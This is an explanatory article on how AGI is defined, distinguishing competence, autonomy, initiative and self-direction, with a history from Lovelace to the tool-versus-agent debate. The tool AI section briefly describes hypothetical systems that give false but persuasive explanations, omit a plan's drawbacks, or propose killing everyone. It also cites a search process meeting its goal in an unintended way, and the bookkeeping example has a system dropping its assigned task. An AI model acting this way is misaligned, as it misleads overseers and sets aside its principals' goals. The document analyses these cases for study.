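# Definitions of AGI: Task Competence, Autonomy, Initiative and Self-Direction

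## What "without external direction" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program or a translation system, which does one kind of work and cannot apply what it has learned to another. *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, defines AGI by competence that transfers across arbitrary tasks and adds that there is no agreed test for it.

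A common definition of AGI is reliable human-level performance on any task without external direction. Most of that wording raises questions of degree about how reliable the system must be, which humans it must match, and how many tasks it must perform. The phrase "without external direction" is ambiguous in a different way, because there are several kinds of direction, and a system may need some but not others.

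Definitions word this condition differently. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence AGI* uses "without human intervention". Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces a passage in which the US Congress, defining AI in general, describes systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight". Intervention, oversight and direction are different things. A manager who silently watches every entry a bookkeeper makes is overseeing the work without intervening in it. If the manager instead says "do the March accounts" and leaves for a week, she has directed the work but not overseen it.

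This looseness affects both law and public claims about AGI. Congress has since set up a committee of defence officials to plan for AGI, but Lawfare points out that the law doesn't define the term. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also gave no definition or test when he declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

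### Five things a person may supply

Someone who gives work to a person or a machine may have to provide five things. The trigger is whatever starts the work, such as a message, a click or a knock on the door. The task is the piece of work, such as closing the March accounts. The goal is what the task is for, here accounts that the owner and the tax office can rely on. The steps are the order of work, such as the bank statement first, then unpaid bills, then the report. Corrections are everything the person adds once work has begun, including approvals ("yes, post that") and complaints ("that invoice belongs in April").

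A person can let an agent choose its tasks without letting it choose its goal. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests a language model as the finance chief of a simulated company. The instructions give the model the goal of keeping the company's cash above zero at all times, but they prescribe no order of steps. The simulation still supplies the trigger by giving the model a turn when each new month begins. It also limits the choice of task, because every month must end in exactly one of three actions: requesting funds, closing the books, or passing.

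All five concern direction during the work, but people also shape an AI system beforehand. The IEEE page reports the objection that human engineers still decide what problem a system will solve, design its network and assemble its training data. People also disagree about whether this counts as external direction. Parents and teachers shape human workers too, but people don't usually say that a worker's former teachers are directing their current work.

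### One bookkeeping system, four stages

Suppose a small firm has an AI system that keeps its books. ("Notices" and "decides" below describe what such a system does. They imply nothing about experience.)

The owner asks how much the firm spent on freight in March, and the system reads the ledger and returns the right figure. The owner has supplied the trigger and the task, keeps the goal in mind, and determines the steps by dividing a larger job into questions. The system contributes task competence, which is how well it does the work someone gives it.

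Next the owner says only "close the March accounts". A month-end close involves reconciling the ledger with the bank statement, recording expenses that the firm has incurred but not yet paid, posting the remaining transactions and producing reports. The system works out the order of these steps, recovers from its own mistakes and hands back finished books. This adds autonomy, because the system carries a given task through without step-by-step instruction or approval.

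*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on this kind of work in July 2026, using 160 bookkeeping tasks that experts had written and solved. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. But no model passed more than 21.5% of the tasks even once in eight tries, and none passed more than 2.6% on all eight. The 2.6% is low partly because random errors add up over repeated tries. A bookkeeper who gets a task right nine times in ten, with errors falling at random, gets it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. For an owner who plans to leave for a week, though, the eight-in-a-row figure is the relevant one, so useful autonomy depends on reliability as well as average skill.

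Suppose that during the March close, the system finds two payments of the same amount to the same supplier, four days apart. The owner's instruction did not mention duplicates. The system pulls the invoices, finds only one, and sends the owner a note. The owner supplied the goal of accurate books, but the system chose the new task and started it without being prompted. This is initiative, which means starting useful work nobody asked for, in service of goals already given.

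Whether an action counts as initiative depends on what the person had already asked for. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists business software agents that match invoices between companies, flag discrepancies and propose ways to resolve them. From outside, this looks just like the duplicate payment case, but somebody gave these agents the job of looking for discrepancies, so they are carrying out an assignment when they find one.

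At the last stage, the system leaves the accounts half done and starts compiling a history of double-entry bookkeeping, because it ranks that project as a better use of its time. This is self-direction, which means choosing which goals to pursue as well as how to pursue them.

| What the system does | Trigger | Task | Goal | Steps | Corrections | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Task competence |
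| Closes the accounts when told to | Owner | Owner | Owner | System | Mostly system | Autonomy |
| Investigates a double payment unasked | System | System | Owner | System | Mostly system | Initiative |
| Turns to a project of its own | System | System | System | System | System | Self-direction |

Whether an action counts as initiative or self-direction depends on how the goal is worded. If the system had started redesigning the firm's delivery routes, an owner who had asked for accurate books would see a change of goal, while one who had asked for "help making this firm profitable" would see initiative. A goal as broad as "be useful" covers almost anything helpful. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton draw the line between sub-goals and end goals. The AI systems they describe form sub-goals freely, while people mostly set the end goal,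 as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. Chai and Railton add that agency doesn't require this arrangement, since people form and revise their end goals as well as their plans.

The four qualities can occur separately, even though each stage in the story builds on the last. A trainee accountant who gets every entry right but asks permission before each one has high competence and little autonomy. Chai and Railton's robot vacuum cleaner is nearly the reverse. It learns a map of the room, starts itself from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. It needs no trigger or step-by-step instructions from a person, but it can only clean a floor. It also has no initiative, because cleaning that floor is the job its owner gave it. A clerk who searches the ledgers for frauds that don't exist has plenty of initiative but poor competence, and a clerk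 who quits to write a novel is self-directed even if the novel is bad.

Researchers who define AI agents draw similar distinctions, though not always the same ones. Chai and Railton list seven dimensions of agency, including goal-directedness, planning and learning, and treat autonomy as the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition of "agent", and they distinguish autonomy (operating without external guidance) from goal-directed behaviour (forming, understanding and achieving objectives). They also cite OpenAI's definition of agents, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Both definitions concern who decides the steps. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers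 put capability and autonomy on separate scales.

### Responsive systems and the agent loop

A language model on its own is a responsive system, meaning that it computes only when it receives an input and stops when it has answered. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of fixed parameters. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are short chunks that are each represented by a number. The model uses the sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The software then converts the new tokens back into text, and the computation stops.

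A language model runs only when a program calls it. *Using the Messages API* explains that Anthropic's interface for programmers is stateless, so a developer's program normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The user sees one continuing exchange, but the model processes each message as a separate computation on a longer transcript. Developers can write some of the earlier "replies" themselves, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's side until five minutes after the last request, but the model doesn't run while the conversation is stored. People, by contrast, go on thinking when nobody has given them anything to do.

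The freight question needs no more than one such call. The month-end close does, because the system has to open files, make entries and see what came of them. Engineers get this by putting the model inside a loop. The loop belongs to the harness, the software around a model that calls it, stores its notes, gives it tools and passes its actions on. In outline:

```
transcript = instructions + user's request
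repeat:
    output = model(transcript)
    add output to transcript
    if output contains an action:
        result = carry out the action
        add result to transcript
    else:
        show output to the user and stop
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An action might be a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the list to the transcript, and the model's next output depends on that list. A single request can lead to hundreds of actions. When the transcript nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The model is still responding to input, but its own last action now produces that input.

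Of the five things supplied from outside, the loop removes the need for the steps and some of the corrections. When a command fails, the error message goes into the transcript and the model can try something else. People still make the other corrections. Codex's instructions cover when to ask the user for permission to run a command, and in Bolin's example the user looks at a finished diagram and complains that the bike shed is missing. The trigger, the task and the goal still come from outside, in the line of pseudocode above the loop.

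A timer can start an agent's run in place of a person. In spring 2026 OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal AI agent, prompted its model every 30 minutes by default with a standing instruction to read a checklist and follow it strictly. The user normally wrote that checklist, so the task still came from a person. If the checklist file was blank, the program skipped the run to save money. If there was no file, the run went ahead and the model's output determined what happened next. By November this had become an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

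The name overstates what a timer does. Only the run without a checklist leaves room for initiative, and even there the designers discouraged it. The spring version's standard prompt told the model not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and to send a fixed all-clear if nothing needed attention. The AI company Nous Research has a similar timer for its Hermes agent. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a "don't-invent-work guard", an instruction to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed.

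### Capability and propensity

Whether a model does anything with an opening of that kind is partly a question about its tendencies. Researchers distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. For capability they start from a standard model in educational testing:

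P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance of success is one half when θ = b, and it always rises with ability.

Propensities do not work like that, because a system can have too much of one. Take their example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 at even odds and $500 at odds of one in a hundred. On average the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both get it wrong with their arithmetic intact. So the formula for propensity has two limits, a lower one l and an upper one u:

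P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

θ now stands for the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak, midway between the limits, equals 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families toward one pole or the other on four propensities, risk aversion among them. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone.

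Initiative was not among the four, but too little or too much of it can also make a job fail. A bookkeeping system that never looks beyond its instructions lets the double payment through, while one that investigates every rounding difference never finishes the March accounts. Suppose initiative is scored from −3 to +3 and the job goes well between −1 and +2. With a basic steepness of 1, their full formula (which steepens the curve for narrow bands) gives a 100% chance of success in the middle of that band, about 55% at +2 and 14% at +3.

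Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, including intrinsic motivation and self-direction. Self-direction is a value from human psychology, roughly the importance someone places on independent thought and action, which differs from setting one's own goals. So far they have checked only how consistently a model rates the test questions against their scales. They have not used the battery to measure any AI system, and they leave the study of agents to later work.

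A capability test, however hard, cannot show initiative, because the examiner provides the task, and initiative means coming up with the task oneself. If the bookkeeping system is told to find any duplicate payments, a perfect score proves that it can find them, but is no evidence that it would look for them when the owner asks only for the March close.

Inaction is just as hard to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it. A system that closes the books without mentioning the double payment may have missed it, may have found it but not tend to report such things, or may be under an instruction like the one in Hermes. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a less clear-cut case, in which a model can correctly identify a discrepancy early on and then leave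 it out of the final journal entry. To tell these cases apart, an examiner needs at least two runs on the same ledger, one that asks for duplicates and one that asks only for the close. If the system finds the payment when asked but doesn't mention it otherwise, inability is unlikely to be the reason, though the examiner still has to check what the instructions allowed.

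## 1950 to 2007: from Lovelace's objection to the first definitions of AGI

The question of how much direction a machine needs is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that could in principle run any program, though he never finished building it. Ada Lovelace described the design in a memoir of the 1840s, writing that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her day, ordering a machine to do something meant writing out every operation in advance, so on her account people supply the steps as well as the task and the goal.

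Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of such general-purpose machines, replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator asks all the questions, so a machine that only responds could win.

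### What Turing answered and what he left open

Turing first argued that Lovelace's objection reflected the evidence available to her, which was not enough to show a limit on all machines. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any discrete-state machine, meaning one that moves in definite steps from one state to another. If some machine of that kind could think for itself, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could too. The argument does not show that such a machine is possible, and Turing did not claim that anyone had built one.

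He then took up the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he denied this too. Machines often surprised him because he predicted their behavior hastily or not at all. He might assume that two voltages were equal, forget the assumption, and find the result unexpected. He thought the objection rested on the false idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

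Turing expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. That seems right, but it makes surprise poor evidence that the machine originated anything. An owner who asks a machine what her firm spent on freight may be surprised by the figure, even though she supplied the trigger, the task and the goal.

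Later in the paper, Turing came closer to the question of direction. He wrote that a person can "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) below its critical size, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they received, while a few were supercritical and would build a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

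If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, and r is below 1, one injected idea produces an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas, counting itself. That is two ideas when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. But r only determines how long the thinking continues once it has started. Even in Turing's supercritical pile, the first neutron comes from outside, and so does the trigger for a language model in an agent loop.

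Turing proposed building a thinking machine by programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would send reward signals, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely to. Turing tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also saw that such signals carry little information. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

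So he added a second channel, for orders in a symbolic language. Suppose the machine has stored two facts, that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. It combines them into a command, and it is built so that the homework then starts automatically.

Learning does undermine part of Lovelace's remark. The teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what happened inside it, so Turing found it strange to say that the machine could do only what people know how to order it to do. The machine might even produce some of its own rules of method by generalising from experience, and it would then be deciding the steps itself.

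In all of this, the teacher starts the work and sets the goal. The machine does its homework because the teacher demands it, and Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", without discussing where another criterion would come from. He also predicted machines that would rewrite their own programs to achieve "some purpose" more effectively, and again took the purpose as given. He had a good answer to the objection that machines do only what people foresee, but he left open who starts a machine and what goal it pursues.

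### Gubrud and Nilsson: competence on call

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) warned that AI and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race. He defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

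In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) criticise the comparison with the brain because it concerns how a system works rather than what it can do. Gubrud did not rely heavily on the comparison. He added that the systems need not be conscious or modelled on the brain, and do not need abilities irrelevant to their application.

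The word "usable" in the last clause shows that Gubrud wanted a term for systems that people would use. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. These tasks take a good deal of autonomy, since a commander who had to dictate every step of a battle plan would gain little from the system, but the decision to fight still belongs to somebody else. Gubrud feared a fully automated war machine that people could order into action "without delay or resistance". His AGI is dangerous partly because it would not get tired, go home or refuse to fight, as human workers and soldiers can.

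Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a related standard in 2005 for what he called human-level AI. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his proposal to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample list, from the America's Job Bank register, includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and asked what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of these jobs.

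MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson later relaxed one condition, so that machines only had to be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone used them to do so. One reason was that many of the jobs would probably disappear, as buggy-whip making had. Morris and colleagues also prefer to judge systems by what they can do rather than by whether they are deployed, because legal or ethical obstacles can prevent the use of a capable system.

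The employment test can require more or less initiative, depending on how the examiner runs it. MIRI, a research institute that studies advanced AI, suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driving licence. An exam, like any capability test, cannot show initiative, but a month of real shifts could, because a security guard who never noticed an open window would fail at the job. The employer would still have chosen the goal, so even the full version of Nilsson's test does not require self-direction. OpenAI's 2018 charter later defined AGI by paid work too, and explicitly required autonomy.

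### Goertzel and Pennachin: "autonomous self-control"

Today's use of the name "artificial general intelligence" began separately in 2001, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book under that title in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, reports that he did not know of Gubrud's work.

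Their definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, first requires an AGI to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", which Gubrud and Nilsson had not required. The AGI must also cope with many kinds of complex problem in different settings, and be able to learn how to handle new ones that were unknown to it when its makers built it.

The opening clause requires more than competence, so a system that did every job on Nilsson's list without any understanding of itself would pass his test but not meet this definition. "Self-control" could mean that a system controls its own conduct, for example by checking its work, catching its mistakes and stopping when it is unsure. A bookkeeping system would need a fair amount of this to close the March accounts unaided. The term could also mean that a system controls its own aims, like the system that drops the accounts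 to write a history of bookkeeping. The other clauses do not show which meaning is intended, since a system can learn to solve new problems that people have set for it.

The weaker reading fits better with what the two men wrote elsewhere. Goertzel also defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", without specifying whose goals. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI among computer scientists as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. So the people who spread the term used it from early on both with and without a requirement of self-control.

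### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg soon helped to produce a much more exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of human intelligence from experts, looked for their common features and condensed them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation that applies equally to a person, a dog or a program:

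Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent is π (pi), and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. An environment, such as a game, is μ (mu), and E is the set of environments included in the sum. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to the expected reward. Σ means that the weighted rewards are added together.

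At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, which is correct half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will learn this from the results and change its guess.

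When rewards are added up, which agent scores higher can depend on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. They also require the environments to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate their probabilities.

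K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string generally has no short program. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k from 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

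A toy case with only two environments, of complexity 1 bit and 3 bits, shows how the weights work. Policies A and B are two possible agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| Complex | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
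| Total | | | | | 0.475 | 0.400 |

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.70 against 0.55, but A has the higher universal intelligence because it does better where the weight is greater. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, so a specialist still scores badly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excelled in one fairly complex environment and was useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one.

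### An ideal scorer that never chooses a goal

The equation measures the agent, but the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter explain that a goal built into the agent would have limited it to that one goal, and a goal stated in words would have required language, which even a clever dog lacks. A reward signal avoids both problems, and it is also how people train animals. In a narrow sense the agent's goal never changes, because it always tries to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns the reward, and that can be anything.

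This setup is close to Turing's teacher, who gives rewards and punishments, except that the agent also receives observations. It has a problem that Legg and Hutter had noticed in animal tests, where an animal has to work out what the task is as well as how to do it, so a poor result may reflect a failure at either. In 2019, François Chollet proposed a rival measure based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

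The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and how well it fits the history so far, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores without being told to if exploring is likely to increase its reward. AIXI has full autonomy in deciding how to act, but it doesn't choose its goal.

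Self-direction can even lower an agent's score. If the environment rewards only accurate accounts, a system that leaves them unfinished to write a history of bookkeeping loses reward, however good the history is. Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence on the world. They allowed that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but said its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

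Legg and Hutter applied the same standard to what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. They answered that they would not care how such a machine worked, as long as it succeeded across a wide range of environments. On this view, thinking between tasks counts only if it later earns more reward.

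### Objections and replies

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every case, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is meant as a definition, which need not double as a practical test. They compare it to randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest trying the agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. In the C-Test, an earlier test built on similar ideas, people continue letter series such as a, d, g, j. The distinction between a definition and a test is fair, but any claim to have measured an agent's general intelligence would depend on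 the sample of environments.

Results also depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But a few bits can reverse a ranking. If both environments in the toy case had a complexity of 2 bits, A would score 0.275 and B 0.35. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. They propose using only simple reference machines and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody had found an elegant solution.

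Some critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the definition a conscientious effort but does not accept Occam's razor as its motivation. Legg and Hutter defend the principle with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, handing it over if the player says yes and keeping it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes on that round. A dim player who says no survives by luck, but yes was still the intelligent answer because, on the evidence, it was the most likely to succeed.

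The game is a good argument for agents expecting simple patterns to continue, but a weaker one for giving simple environments so much of the score. Suppose one of Nilsson's jobs, such as paralegal, could be described in 1,000 bits, which is surely too few. Its weight would be 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^301, so an agent could fail completely at that job and still do very well on Legg and Hutter's measure. They also wondered whether humans would score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

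Legg and Hutter's largest concession concerns their use of reward to stand in for goals. They admit that the universe does not give rewards to particular agents, and that in humans the signal is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and issues rewards. They made the goal system part of the environment for convenience.

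Separating it out would still not let the agent choose its goals, just as people don't choose to find burns painful. Legg and Hutter also could not just give the agent control of the goal system. A perfect agent would then always give itself the maximum reward, which they compare to a person taking drugs, and its score would no longer depend on how well it did anything else.

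## 2012 to 2019: whether general competence requires an agent

Legg and Hutter's equation can only score an agent, because it adds up the rewards that follow from actions. In the 2010s, several writers debated whether a system could match people at every task without being an agent. In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out to reach a goal, which somebody else may have set. Most were concerned with safety, since a system that takes no actions looks easier to control. Their arguments also matter for the definition of AGI, because they disagreed about whether people can keep directing a system without making it less competent.

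### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question in a review of the Singularity Institute, the research group later renamed MIRI. He criticized the institute for assuming that AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

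Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action. The tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Suppose a firm wants to cut its bank charges, and the cheapest option is to change banks. The agent moves the account, while the tool puts changing banks at the top of a list. The tool's program has no instruction to bring about a high P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

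He thought this should be the default picture of AGI, since practically all existing software could run as a tool. He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring options before carrying any of them out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can build a system that scores options without acting on them.

Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend gathering more. Others expected people to build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky did not rule this out, but said the remedy was security against reckless builders.

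Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year, focusing on the step that Karnofsky had treated as mere display. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of move sequences, and a system that proposed a DNA sequence as a cancer cure might have no explanation that a person could check. A tool must therefore choose what to tell its user, and programmers must specify what makes one explanation better than another. If they reward explanations that lead to good results, a false but persuasive one may score well.

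*Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, describes an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would let people refuse the first plan, but only if its summary made clear what the plan involved. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary might omit a plan's main drawback or describe the plan as attractively as possible.

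Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval. People mostly notice the software that communicates with them. This is a good reply to the argument from existing software, but neither it nor the problem of explanation shows that a tool would be less competent than an agent. Yudkowsky left open whether a tool might be the best design.

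### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems into four types, which differ in how much direction they need from people.

| Type | What it does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Produces information, without a design that makes it pursue goals | The occasion, the question, the purpose and any action on the result |
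| Oracle | Answers questions | Each question and any action on the answer |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Each command |
| Sovereign | Acts on a broad and possibly long-term mandate | The mandate |

A genie has autonomy because it works out the steps itself. A sovereign also needs initiative because its broad mandate does not list the tasks. Despite its name, a sovereign need not be self-directed, since its makers can set the mandate. Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to this part of the book, that an AI with an ordinary office job could count as a sovereign.

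Oracles, genies and sovereigns can stand in for each other. A genie that receives only questions works as an oracle. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions, which lets a person do what a genie would have done. A genie that can predict its owner's commands could act before hearing them, which would make it hard to tell from a sovereign. Bostrom concluded that the types could all ultimately achieve the same things and differ only in which safety precautions suit them.

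If he was right, a definition of AGI based only on results could not exclude a sufficiently good oracle. But the equivalence depends on people being able to follow the oracle's instructions in time. Someone can bake a cake from written steps, but can't drive safely that way, because reading an instruction for each turn of the steering wheel would take too long.

Grace describes direction from people and goal-directedness in the machine as rough substitutes, since one of them has to guide the work. Human direction takes little effort if a person checks in once a day, but it is very slow if the person must understand every decision about how the machine uses its own resources. As a possible exception to this trade-off, Grace imagines a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular books, without trying to reach any particular outcome. It would need little supervision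 and have little goal-directedness, though Grace expects this to work only for a limited range of tasks.

Bostrom doubted that a very powerful tool would stay passive. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, programmers can specify what counts as success and have the software search for a solution. A sophisticated search may include plans for managing the search itself, such as acquiring more computers. In an example Bostrom gave, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor such circuits normally need. The search produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The example shows that a search can meet its criterion in a way nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that a search would act outside its task, because the researchers had given it the job of trying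 out circuits on real hardware.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

In an essay drawing mostly on research from 2016 to 2018, Gwern argued that tools would lose to agents both economically and intellectually. The economic argument starts with what customers want. A driver wants to reach the destination, and good directions are only a means of getting there. An investor wants profits rather than excellent advice about which stock to buy. A system that delivers the result is therefore worth more than one that leaves the last step to the customer.

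That last step also limits how fast the whole process can go. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a person takes up a fraction h of the total time, and engineers make the machine's part s times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a bookkeeping system takes nine minutes to prepare a batch of entries, and the owner takes one minute to approve it. If the system becomes ten times faster, the batch takes 1.9 minutes instead of ten, so the whole process is 5.3 times faster. The owner's share of the time rises from 10% to 53%. Even an infinitely fast system could not make the process more than ten times faster. In Gwern's example of high-frequency share trading, a supervisor who accounts for half the delay limits the firm to trading at most twice as fast as it does now.

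People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly won because an opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click. People then mostly shifted to preparing openings before the game.

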